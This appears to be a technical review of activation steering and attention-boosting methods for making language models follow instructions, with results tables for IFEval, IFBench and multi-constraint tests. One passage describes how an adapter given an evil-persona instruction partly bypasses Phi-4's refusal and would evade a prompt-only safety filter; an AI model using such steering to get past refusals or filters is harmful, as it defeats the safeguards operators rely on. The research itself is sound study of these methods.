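Qwen's trouble with languages needs another explanation. An edit that carries little information about the language but still moves the activation could well turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the adapter alone conveys languages badly. Asked for a joke in Swahili through the adapter alone, Gemma wrote an English joke at α = 1 and nothing at α = 2. Qwen, with the adapter alone, used the right language 7 times out of 31. But Gemma did no better (5 out of 31) and still gained slightly in the combined condition,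 so a poor vector-only score doesn't show that a vector will do harm.

The adapter's design also matters. For every model except Ministral, the researchers trained a smaller version on the same data (4.1 million parameters on Gemma). With it, Qwen's accuracy on languages fell only to 90.3%. In the combined condition at α = 1, the smaller adapter beat plain prompting in all five models and the larger adapter in four. When the constraint was not in the prompt, the larger adapter was better in four of the five. Wrapping remained a weakness, with Qwen and Llama both at 72.3%.

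With the prompt alone, Phi-4 follows only 21.2% of punctuation rules and Ministral only 39.4%. Adding the adapter at α = 1 doesn't help, but α = 2 raises these rates to 42.4% and 60.6%. The guidance formula would predict this for an instruction that lowers the probability of a comma only slightly, because a small effect must be amplified a lot before a whole answer is free of commas.

### Whole-response and local constraints at higher levels

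In Gemma, raising α helps whole-response constraints and hurts local ones. The other models do not follow this pattern as neatly:

| Model | Whole response: prompt-only (%) | Combined, α = 0.5 (%) | Combined, α = 2 (%) | Local: prompt-only (%) | Combined, α = 0.5 (%) | Combined, α = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 81.1 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen | 82.0 | 82.0 | 78.8 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
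| Llama | 83.1 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| Phi-4 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| LFM2.5 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| Ministral | 61.2 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 66.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 |

Qwen does the opposite of Gemma at α = 2, with a loss on whole-response constraints and a small gain on local ones.

The local average also combines two opposite trends. At α = 2, accuracy on exact word positions drops to 50.0% in Gemma (from 89.5% with the prompt alone), 55.3% in Llama (from 78.9%) and 63.2% in Phi-4 (from 84.2%), while accuracy on keywords and markers rises in all three models. A developer who needs a word at an exact place would do better to use a low α or turn the adapter off for that constraint. At α = 0.5, accuracy on word positions falls by less than three points in Gemma and rises by five in Llama.

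### Constraints the adapter had not seen

All 25 of IFEval's constraint types occur in the adapter's training data, each in at least 340 instructions. The researchers removed instructions whose wording matched the test, but following a familiar rule in new wording is still a fairly easy test. The training data also included 376 of IFEval's base queries without their constraints. On the 165 prompts with new base queries, the combined condition at α = 1 scored between 1.8 points below and 11.5 points above prompting, similar to the full results.

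IFBench is a harder test. The researchers removed constraints that resembled the training data, which left 219 prompts with 35 types of constraint. The table gives the share of individual constraints met. The α = 2 column for the combined condition pools the paper's separate figures for whole-response and local constraints.

| Model | Prompt-only (%) | Vector-only, α = 2 (%) | Combined, α = 0.5 (%) | Combined, α = 1 (%) | Combined, α = 2 (%) |
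|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 20.6 | 15.9 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen | 38.1 | 18.7 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama | 25.4 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| Phi-4 | 19.0 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| LFM2.5 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Ministral | 17.1 | 13.9 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 23.0 |

With the adapter alone, every model satisfies the constraint less often than with the written instruction alone. The adapter still conveys some of the instruction, since the models satisfy the constraint on only 8% to 10% of these prompts when they get neither. When the two are combined at α = 1, four models do better than with the written instruction alone and two do worse.

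The effect of α is quite different here than on IFEval. The mild setting of 0.5 helped five of the six models on IFEval but lowers the score of all six here, although for Gemma and Phi-4 the difference is a single constraint. At α = 2, five models score higher than with the prompt alone, and Gemma gains almost nine points. The reason is unclear, but the adapter's direction may be less accurate on unfamiliar constraints, so that a small edit disturbs the answer without conveying much of the rule. The benchmark is also small, so a one-point difference is two or three constraints.

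### Side effects at high levels

Answers become less coherent as α rises. The researchers measured this on persona instructions, such as being humorous or optimistic, with three judge models scoring coherence out of 100. Gemma scored 84.2 with the persona in the prompt, 78.5 with the adapter added at α = 1, and 68.1 at α = 2. Llama fell from 86.4 to 75.7 and then 58.1. The gains on IFBench at α = 2 may come with a similar loss of coherence.

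When Llama sampled tokens from its whole vocabulary at α = 1 with the persona in the prompt, 26.8% of its answers became incoherent, compared with 5.2% without the adapter. Sampling only from the 64 most likely tokens removed the problem. The researchers suggest the incoherence arose because training compared only the most likely tokens, so the adapter never learned to keep the probabilities of very unlikely ones low.

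Writing the instruction in the prompt can also cancel the adapter's effect. When the prompt asks Phi-4 to adopt an evil persona, it refuses even with the adapter added, and its persona score never exceeds 0.4 out of 100. When only the adapter receives the instruction, the score reaches 24.4 at α = 2. The written request seems to trigger a refusal that the adapter alone partly avoids. The researchers point out that a safety filter that examines only the prompt would miss an instruction given only to the adapter.

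### Instructions that fade over a conversation

Steering at every token might protect an instruction from drift, and *DIAL* includes a test of this over several turns. The researchers gave Gemma ten requests in a row, kept all the answers in the context, and specified a concept to work into the answers. The prompt mentioned the concept only in the first turn, while the adapter steered toward it at every token with α = 2. Judge models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2:

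| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Vector-only | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

By turn 10, the prompted model's score was close to 0.16, its score with no instruction. The adapter's effect also weakened, but much less. Training the adapter with earlier conversation turns in the context removed most of the weakening.

The prompted model's score falls by more than half between the first and second turns, which seems too sudden to be caused by the instruction fading as text accumulates. Gemma may have interpreted the instruction as applying only to the first request, as a person might. This would still annoy users, but a clearer prompt ("in all your answers") might fix it.

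Repeating the instruction in every turn removes this ambiguity. The model then scored 1.27 at turn 10 with the prompt alone and 1.62 with both the prompt and the adapter. This is the only part of the experiment that tests the combination, and it shows a clear gain late in a conversation. The concepts tested were topics such as superhero stories, so it is still unknown whether the model would follow a comma rule or a word limit equally well.

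### Other ways to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, also train steering to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, but with a separate vector for each constraint. They let the model answer with the instruction in the prompt, keep only answers that pass IFEval's checker, and favor coherent ones. They train the vector to make the model produce the same answers without the instruction. The steering strength at each token is max(0, w·h + b), where h is the activation and w and b are learned. The strength varies because a written instruction changes some activations a lot, such as those at sentence boundaries, and others hardly at all.

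They tested the same four models and the same kinds of format constraints as Stolfo and colleagues. The table shows accuracy with the constraint in the prompt, averaged over constraint types. The "difference in means" column is their rerun of Stolfo and colleagues' method, and the last two columns use vectors trained on successful answers:

| Model | Prompt-only (%) | Plus difference in means (%) | Plus trained vector, fixed strength (%) | Plus trained vector, varying strength (%) |
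|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 81.7 | 78.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 93.1 |

The gains in the last column, 7 to 24 points, are larger than most of the DIAL adapter's. Training only on successful answers is a likely reason, though this test, unlike the DIAL one, also leaves out keywords and length limits. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points compared with prompting alone.

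Testing a vector only without the written constraint can be misleading. In that test, the fixed-strength vectors left three of the four models within about two points of their unsteered accuracy, and anyone relying on that result alone would have discarded them. The same vectors raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points when added to the written constraint.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) apply existing steering vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and a few after it, instead of throughout the answer. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, with less damage to the model's general abilities. It even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu attribute this to later tokens continuing to attend to the edited one, much as they would to an extra word in the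 prompt. They prove that, within a single attention head and under simplifying assumptions, editing one token's activation can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

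## Strengthening the attention paid to the written instruction

Another family of methods makes the model attend more to the tokens of the written instruction instead of adding a vector. These methods work only if the instruction is in the prompt.

Boosting attention to the instruction is a useful comparison for steering because it adds no information beyond the instruction's words. A steering vector might help because it carries information about the constraint, or only because it compensates for the model giving those words too little weight. If boosting attention fixes as many failures as a vector does, the words probably contained enough information already.

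### Three ways to shift attention

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Every token has a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of numbers. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. Because the weights add up to 1, paying more attention to the instruction leaves less for the rest of the text.

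In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced PASTA. In selected attention heads, it multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the instruction by α = 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. To select the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that helped on all the tasks. The selection matters because steering every head in LLaMA-7B made the model worse at producing JSON than no steering.

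SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, steers every head but only when necessary. It measures the share of attention ψ that the instruction receives. If ψ is below a target, it adds log(ψ_target / ψ) to the score of each instruction token, which raises the share to

ψ_new = ψ_target / (1 + ψ_target − ψ)

This is always slightly below the target. If the share already meets the target, SpotLight changes nothing.

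*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, the simplest of the three methods. InstABoost adds the same constant B to the attention scores of all instruction tokens in every head and layer, which multiplies their attention weights by M = e^B before rescaling.

The formulas give very different results for the same head. This table shows the instruction's share of attention after each edit, for three heads that originally gave it 0.1%, 2% and 20%:

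| Method | From 0.1% | From 2% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 9% | 67% | 96% |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| InstABoost, M = 10 | 1% | 17% | 71% |

With α = 0.01, PASTA can leave a head with only 4% of its attention for the user's question and everything else. SpotLight never leaves so little, but it makes its largest changes in heads that put almost no attention on the instruction, and some of those heads may have had other necessary functions. InstABoost leaves such heads almost unchanged.

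### Early results

Zhang and colleagues found that PASTA could improve the format of a model's answers while making them less accurate. They gave models a short biography and asked for the person's occupation as JSON. With PASTA, the share of GPT-J's answers that were valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. This result depended on which attention heads were steered. With heads selected for this task alone, 85.7% of the answers were valid JSON and 79.4% were also correct.

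Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight improved IFEval scores for all seven models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 42% to 51% at the prompt level. These baselines are suspiciously low, since other groups measure about 74% for the same model without steering. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached only 55% with SpotLight. Something in the setup probably lowered the scores, and part of the gain may come from SpotLight offsetting that problem.

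The SpotLight test of longer conversations is more informative. Each conversation began with five constraints, followed by five requests in a row. Without steering, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average over the conversation, compared with 9.3% with SpotLight, so boosting attention seems to counter instruction drift. But in a separate comparison, repeating the constraints in every turn without any steering also cut the drop from about 20% to about 5%, so a developer should try that first.

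### When boosting helps and what it costs

Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the benefit and the damage with a simplified model of attention. They treat the prompt as a set of rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the text, that compete to determine the next step. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at that step, the instruction's total share of attention is approximately

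m·e^B / (m·e^B + k)

Suppose one instruction rule and nine others each get 10% of the attention without a boost. A boost of M = 9 raises the instruction's share to 50% and lowers each of the others to 5.6%, so conflicting text would need 1.8 times as strong an effect to override the instruction. However, the details of the user's question also lose influence by the same factor. If the boost is too strong, the model no longer uses details it needs.

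So boosting attention to the instruction should help when the model could follow it but gives more attention to other text. It shouldn't help much when the model attends to the instruction but can't carry it out, as may happen when it has to write an exact number of words.

The tests of InstABoost used Llama 3 8B and mostly instructions about style and behavior. InstABoost raised success on emotions, such as answering sadly, from 69.3% with the instruction alone to 88.0%, and on personas from 86.0% to 92.5%. It made no difference to question answering. SpotLight did better than InstABoost on emotions (92.7%) but worse than the instruction alone on personas and question answering.

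Too much of either kind of steering damaged the text, but in different ways. In one example, the model was supposed to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" A strong difference-in-means vector produced repetitive nonsense about loss. SpotLight with a target of 0.4 produced readable sentences about feeling sad that never mentioned art. InstABoost still answered the question at M = 19, although a judge model rated the answer less fluent than at M = 3. The vectors in this comparison appear to have replaced the written instruction, so the comparison doesn't show whether boosting attention to the instruction works better than using a vector alongside it.

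### Checking each steered token

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, published at ICLR 2026, introduces DIRECTER, a method meant to avoid oversteering by checking each token before writing it. It boosts attention to the instruction by multiplying the keys of the instruction tokens by 100.

This crude edit multiplies the scores by 100 as well. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so a token whose score goes from 2 to 200 takes almost all of the head's attention. The formula also implies that a token with a score of −1 drops to −100 and loses its attention. The researchers tried multipliers from 10 to 100,000 and found that the exact value hardly matters, so they control the strength by changing the number of layers they steer.

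Before writing the answer, DIRECTER ranks the layers by how much steering each one alone disturbs the model's internal activations. It then does the following for every token:

1. Run the model without steering and note the probability of its most likely token, p_max.
2. If the second most likely token has a probability below β·p_max, with β = 0.5, write the most likely token and move on.
3. Otherwise, run the model again with all layers steered and find the new most likely token.
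4. Accept the steered prediction if the *unsteered* model gave that token a probability p ≥ β·p_max.
5. If it did not, keep only the more sensitive half of the layers and try again.
6. If even steering a single layer fails the check, use the unsteered prediction.

Step 2 saves time without changing a greedily decoded answer, because no token except the original favorite could pass the check.

Suppose the prompt bans commas, and the unsteered model gives a comma a probability of 40%, "and" 28% and "Do" 0.1%. The threshold is half of 40%, or 20%. A 32-layer model might then go through these attempts:

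| Layers steered | Most likely token | Its unsteered probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | "Do" | 0.1% | Reject |
| 16 | "Do" | 0.1% | Reject |
| 8 | "and" | 28% | Accept |

With every layer steered, the model starts copying the instruction ("Do not use commas"). With eight, it writes "and" instead of the comma.

The check also blocks some corrections that would have made the output follow the instruction. If the comma had a probability of 80% and "and" had 10%, DIRECTER would skip steering and write the comma. At β = 0.5, it can never replace a token with a probability above two thirds, since all the other tokens together have less than one third. DIRECTER probably could not have prevented many of the broken word bans in Rana's experiment, because the forbidden word often remained very likely even after the model had read the ban.

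### Correct format, wrong arithmetic

The researchers compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with IFEval and with a test they call GSM8K-Format. This test takes about 1,300 grade-school math problems and asks for the solution and the final answer in a fixed JSON structure. They boosted attention only to the formatting instruction, not to the problem. The IFEval figures are prompt-level accuracies, averaged over strict and loose checking:

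| Method | IFEval (%) | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 75.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA* | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight* | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

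PASTA and SpotLight clearly oversteer the models. With either method, nearly all answers have the right format, and PASTA would rank first on a test of format alone. But the models solve fewer than half of the problems, compared with 82.7% without steering.

The starred rows use weaker settings. PASTA* reduces the attention to other tokens by a factor of 10 instead of 100, and SpotLight* has a target of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Both beat the unsteered model on IFEval, and SpotLight* loses only four points on the math. The researchers call the stronger settings recommended, but Venkateswaran and Contractor use a target of 0.1 for all their models and tasks, so SpotLight* is the fairer comparison. PASTA was also at a disadvantage in both rows because the researchers selected its heads with about 10 examples per task instead of 1,000.

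Tuning can inflate the starred methods' scores too, since the researchers chose these settings on IFEval itself. The math results better test how well the settings carry over to another task.

DIRECTER does not reduce arithmetic accuracy, but worked examples in the prompt match it on both format and answers without any steering. For an application that always needs the same JSON structure, examples are the easier solution. They help much less on IFEval, where the constraints change from prompt to prompt, and DIRECTER does clearly better there.

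DIRECTER gained 5.3 points on IFEval, a net gain of about 29 prompts. The paper doesn't report how many prompts went from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail, but under McNemar's test the gain would be significant at the 0.01 level if no more than about 120 prompts changed in total. On the same model, the DIAL adapter gained 4.4 points at its best level. The two experiments used different prompts and scoring, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that giving more weight to the instruction's existing words can achieve about as much on this model as a trained adapter.

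Other models gained less. DIRECTER raised the average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy by 4.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, by between 1.9 and 3.2 points for three Qwen2.5 models, and by 0.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B.

Some of the gain may occur whichever prompt tokens are scaled. Scaling the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens still raised accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the instruction tokens. The random result varied by about a percentage point between runs, but taken at face value, it accounts for two fifths of DIRECTER's improvement without targeting the instruction.

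GPT-4o-mini judged that 91.7% of DIRECTER's IFEval responses did the underlying task, up from 84.8% without steering. Ten human annotators, who rated the responses to 50 of the prompts, put the figures at 85.9% and 84.0%. They also gave the text the same quality score with and without DIRECTER. The human ratings support the claim that DIRECTER does no harm, but not that it makes the model much better at the task.

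### Adding the check to other methods

The plausibility check compares two predictions, so it doesn't depend on how the steering works. When the check was added to PASTA and SpotLight, each method started at its strong setting and weakened whenever the check failed. PASTA's α went from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, which turns the steering off, while SpotLight's target fell to zero in steps of 0.1. Both methods improved substantially on IFEval, but neither did as well as DIRECTER.

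In one prompt, the model had to repeat the request word for word and then answer it. With PASTA alone, the model wrote "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change", which copies the instruction instead of following it. With the check, the model repeated the request and wrote the requested blog post. Oversteering can therefore break the constraint that the steering is meant to enforce, which helps explain why the strong settings scored below the unsteered model on IFEval.

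The same check could guard against errors from an added steering vector, although the researchers did not try this. It might have stopped Phi-3 from listing Kentucky among the 13 colonies, if the unsteered model gave Kentucky a low probability. It would be less reliable against problems that develop gradually, such as repetition. The unsteered prediction depends on all the preceding text, including the steered tokens, so once an answer has begun to repeat itself, the unsteered model may also give more repetition a high probability.

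### The cost in speed and preparation

DIRECTER produces about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model, roughly the same slowdown as classifier-free guidance on a single request. Most of the delay comes at the start, while it ranks the layers. The first token appears after 1.16 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds without steering. The wait hardly matters for a long essay but would be noticeable in a one-line answer.

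All these methods also require identifying which tokens are the instruction. IFEval prompts often mix the constraint with the request, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them with the constraints in a separate list. When Llama had to find the constraint in the original prompts, DIRECTER's gain fell from 5.3 points to 2.2. For example, one prompt requested a letter to a friend and continued "in all lowercase letters ask them to go and vote". Llama picked out "ask them to go and vote" as the instruction, rather than the lowercase requirement. A steering vector doesn't require finding these tokens, but someone has to build the vector and decide when to use it.

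### Editing keys and values

PASTA and SpotLight need access to the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which avoids needing the table by changing the keys of the highlighted tokens, as DIRECTER does. SEKA strengthens only the parts of each key that tend to change when a passage becomes relevant to the question, rather than scaling the whole key. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, it added 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA.

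They tested it on an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they" while giving a person's occupation. These are the scores for two of the five models, including an adaptive version, AdaSEKA, that chooses which parts of the key to strengthen for each prompt:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.3 | 98.4 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 38.9 | 98.9 |
| PASTA | 67.4 | 91.0 |
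| SEKA | 81.5 | 98.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 93.8 | 99.9 |

Gemma often failed to follow the written instruction, and every kind of attention steering helped. Qwen already followed it almost perfectly without steering, so there was little room for improvement, and PASTA made its performance worse.

V-Steer, a method from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), scales the values instead of the attention weights, so strengthening one token doesn't directly weaken the others. The paper applies it when the system prompt and the user give conflicting written instructions, such as when one asks for an answer in English and the other in French. V-Steer strengthens the system's instruction and weakens the user's, but only in the heads where the user's instruction influences the first token of the answer more than the system's does.

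In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system's instruction in 6.6% of cases without steering and 85.6% with V-Steer. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt instead of steering raised the rate only to 10.8%. These scores measure only whether the answer obeys the system's constraint, so they would not show a loss like the one PASTA and SpotLight caused on the math problems.

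## Several constraints at once

A user may want an answer in German, in lowercase, under 90 words and without a competitor's name. A developer with a steering vector for each constraint can add them all at one layer:

h' = h + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

or add each vector at its own layer, usually the one where it worked best alone. The choice matters because vectors for different constraints can point in partly the same or partly opposite directions.

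### Vectors that overlap

Suppose u₁ and u₂ both have length one and a cosine similarity of ρ. Adding both at the same layer raises the component of h along u₁ by

c₁ + ρc₂

and the component along u₂ by c₂ + ρc₁. If the vectors are at right angles, ρ is zero and neither affects the other's component. If both strengths are 10, each component rises by 10 + 10ρ.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured this similarity between vectors for five tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. For concise and expert it was −0.45, perhaps because their expert tone called for technical vocabulary and research citations, which take up space. For casual and empathetic it was 0.46. The other columns of this table follow from the formula:

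| Pair | Cosine | Push along each direction at strength 10 | Strength needed for a push of 10 | Length of the total edit at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| Two vectors at right angles | 0 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 11.7 |

The concise and expert vectors cancel almost half of each other's effect. A developer can compensate by raising both strengths to 10/(1 + ρ), but this makes the total edit a third longer than for two vectors at right angles, which increases the risk of oversteering. The casual and empathetic vectors reinforce each other, so strengths that worked separately steer almost 50% too strongly when combined.

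Differences in length between vectors can cause more interference than the angle between them. Ghasemi and colleagues also built vectors for personality traits, and at layer 7 the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors of length 28 and 10 have a cosine of −0.45 and are added without rescaling, the sum's component along the shorter vector is 10 − 0.45 × 28 = −2.6. Adding both vectors therefore moves the model away from the property that the shorter one represents.

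### A separate layer for each vector

Using separate layers lets the developer choose the best layer for each constraint, and the layers in between can respond to the first edit before the second is applied. The edits still overlap, because the residual stream carries the first one forward to the layer where the second is applied.

Separate layers also suit the formula that Stolfo and colleagues use for format constraints, which sets the strength by how far the activation is from a target. At the later layer, that activation already includes any effect of the first edit. If someone instead computed both strengths from the same activation and added both vectors there, the component along u₁ would miss its target by ρc₂.

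Stolfo and colleagues applied the two vectors at separate layers in their two-constraint tests, because merging several vectors into one had mostly failed in an earlier study. They paired the brevity vector with the vector for each of the 13 kinds of format constraint in Phi-3, and then the lowercase vector with the subtracted vector for a forbidden word. In both tests, steering improved compliance with both constraints. They plot the gains but do not state their size in the text.

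They don't say whether the prompts also contained the constraints in words. The layer they used could have settled this, since the best layer for the lowercase vector was 18 without the written rule and 30 with it, but they don't specify it. The tests therefore show that two vectors can work together in one small model, but not that they improve on two written constraints.

These combinations are also fairly easy, because a short answer can be in almost any format and writing in lowercase doesn't make it harder to avoid a word. Stolfo and colleagues expect more trouble when constraints conflict.

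### Output language and brevity

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried steering at separate layers in larger models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). Some of their experiments steered output language and answer length together.

They built each language vector from the difference between activations on English text and on text in the target language. The brevity vector came from 540 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that included a phrase such as "Be concise" and one that didn't. They added each vector at or near the layer where it had worked best alone, and always added the language vector at an earlier layer than the brevity vector. In the 8B model, for example, these were layers 6 and 14.

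The test used 70 English prompts. For comparison, the researchers left out the vectors and added a written request such as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." Three measures, each from 0 to 1, went into the score:

- the share of answers in the target language, according to a language classifier
- the relevance and coherence of the answers, according to a judge model
- the reduction in length compared with a baseline answer, so an answer 40% as long scores 0.6

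The joint score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a joint score of 0.54, while their ordinary average is 0.7.

Using the two vectors together generally scored lower than written instructions alone. Results also varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5 14B did best and Llama 3.1 8B worst.

Even an answer that the researchers present as a success is not very good. The question was how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. The steered Llama 8B answered in German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in the right language, but it never mentions herd immunity and contains basic grammatical errors ("Kein Infektion").

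Kang and colleagues suggest that combining the language and brevity vectors is unreliable because the two overlap. The vectors are nearly perpendicular in most layers but have a slightly positive cosine in the later ones. Across languages, the combinations that lost the most tended to have cosines further from zero, with some exceptions. This is only a correlation, and the researchers call the link a conjecture.

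There are two reasons to doubt that overlap is the cause. The vectors overlap in late layers, but the researchers add them in early and middle ones. A slight positive overlap should also strengthen the effects of both vectors a little rather than cancel them.

The correlation could instead come from how the tokenizer splits text in different languages. The overlap is larger for languages that need more tokens, and the brevity measure counts tokens. If the baseline answer is in English, an equally brief answer in one of those languages gets a lower score even if the vectors don't interfere with each other.

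The scoring also makes it hard to tell how much adding the brevity vector weakens the language vector's effect. Language steering alone is scored on language and relevance, while the combination is also scored on length reduction. If language and relevance stay at 0.9 but length reduction is 0.6, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.77 even if neither vector has weakened the other.

This study compares vectors with prompts but does not combine them, so it can't show whether adding either vector to the written request would have helped.

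### What each trait loses

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) report a larger comparison of ways to combine vectors. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some preferences resemble format constraints, such as using bullet points or putting words in capitals for emphasis, while others concern style, such as sarcasm or archaic language. The vectors replaced written preferences, so these results are also for vectors alone.

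A judge model scored how clearly each trait appeared in an answer and how coherent the answer was, both from 0 to 100. The table shows what happened when the researchers applied two vectors at once. "Change" is the difference in average trait score from using each vector alone:

| Method | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
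| Overlap removed, then added | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned vectors averaged | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit-length vectors averaged, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit-length vectors averaged, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The loss is at least 15 points, although Subbiah and colleagues describe it as at least 15%. Vectors used alone scored between 72 and 77 on average, so each trait lost between about a fifth and a half of its strength. One trait also often dominated the other. When the researchers averaged tuned vectors in Llama, for example, the first trait scored 61.9 and the second 42.8.

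Adding each vector at a separate layer produced much less coherent text than averaging unit-length vectors at one layer. This seems to contradict the advice to give each vector its own layer, but averaging also steered more weakly, which could explain its better coherence. With separate layers, each vector kept the strength that had worked best for it alone, typically between one and five times the vector's original length. Averaging two unit-length vectors gave each a strength of only about one typical vector length.

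The layers were also close together. The researchers considered only layers 16 and 20 for each trait, and if both traits did best at the same layer, they moved one vector to the adjacent layer. For pairs with different best layers, the first three methods in the table are identical. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the vectors would work in layers that are far apart, as they were in Stolfo and colleagues' tests.

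Averaging also weakens every vector as the number of traits grows. With a shared strength of α, each of n vectors gets α/n, so going from two traits to four halves each vector's strength. This fits the researchers' later results on writing summaries and emails. With unit-length averaging, the text became more coherent as they added traits, but the traits became weaker. At four traits, most methods had an average trait score of zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2.

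### Rotating the activation instead

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, avoids adding up separate pushes. It takes the part of the activation that lies along the directions for all the target traits and rotates it toward a single combined target. At each token, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the activation's component sₖ along each trait's direction uₖ.
2. Compute a weight gₖ = max(0, −sₖ), so only traits that the activation currently points away from get any weight.
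3. Add up the weighted directions and scale the result to length one. Call this target t.
4. Split the activation into the part within the space spanned by the trait directions and the part at right angles to that space.
5. Replace the first part with a vector of the same length pointing along t, and leave the second part unchanged.

Suppose two traits have directions at right angles, and the activation's components along them are −3 and −4. (This example leaves out the second direction that the full method uses for each trait.) The weights are 3 and 4, so t is (0.6, 0.8). The part of the activation in the plane of these two directions has length 5, and the rotation turns it from (−3, −4) to (3, 4). It now points toward both traits, and the activation's length is unchanged.

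The published pseudocode may have a weakness when only one of two traits needs correction. If the components are 3 and −4, only the second trait gets any weight, so t is (0, 1) and the result is (0, 5). The second trait improves, but the first drops from 3 to 0. However, the main text suggests that the rotation may involve only one trait's directions in such cases, which would prevent this loss.

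The rotation can be too weak when the activation has only a small component along the trait directions, so the researchers usually add a slight push afterward. They tune its size for each combination of traits.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on every pair and triple of the five tones, without asking for the tones in the prompt. A judge model scored how strongly each answer expressed them, from 0 to 10. These are the averages over the three models:

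| Method | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.04 | 5.20 |
| Adding the vectors | 5.80 | 5.62 |
| ORBIT | 6.16 | 5.68 |

ORBIT did better than addition with two tones, but the difference almost disappeared with three. Its advantage was much larger on personality traits such as humor and empathy, where three traits averaged 3.59 with ORBIT and 2.13 with addition.

Averages also don't show how often a tone fails to improve. When steering the 3B model toward two tones at once, ORBIT improved 55% of the targeted tones, and addition improved 49%.

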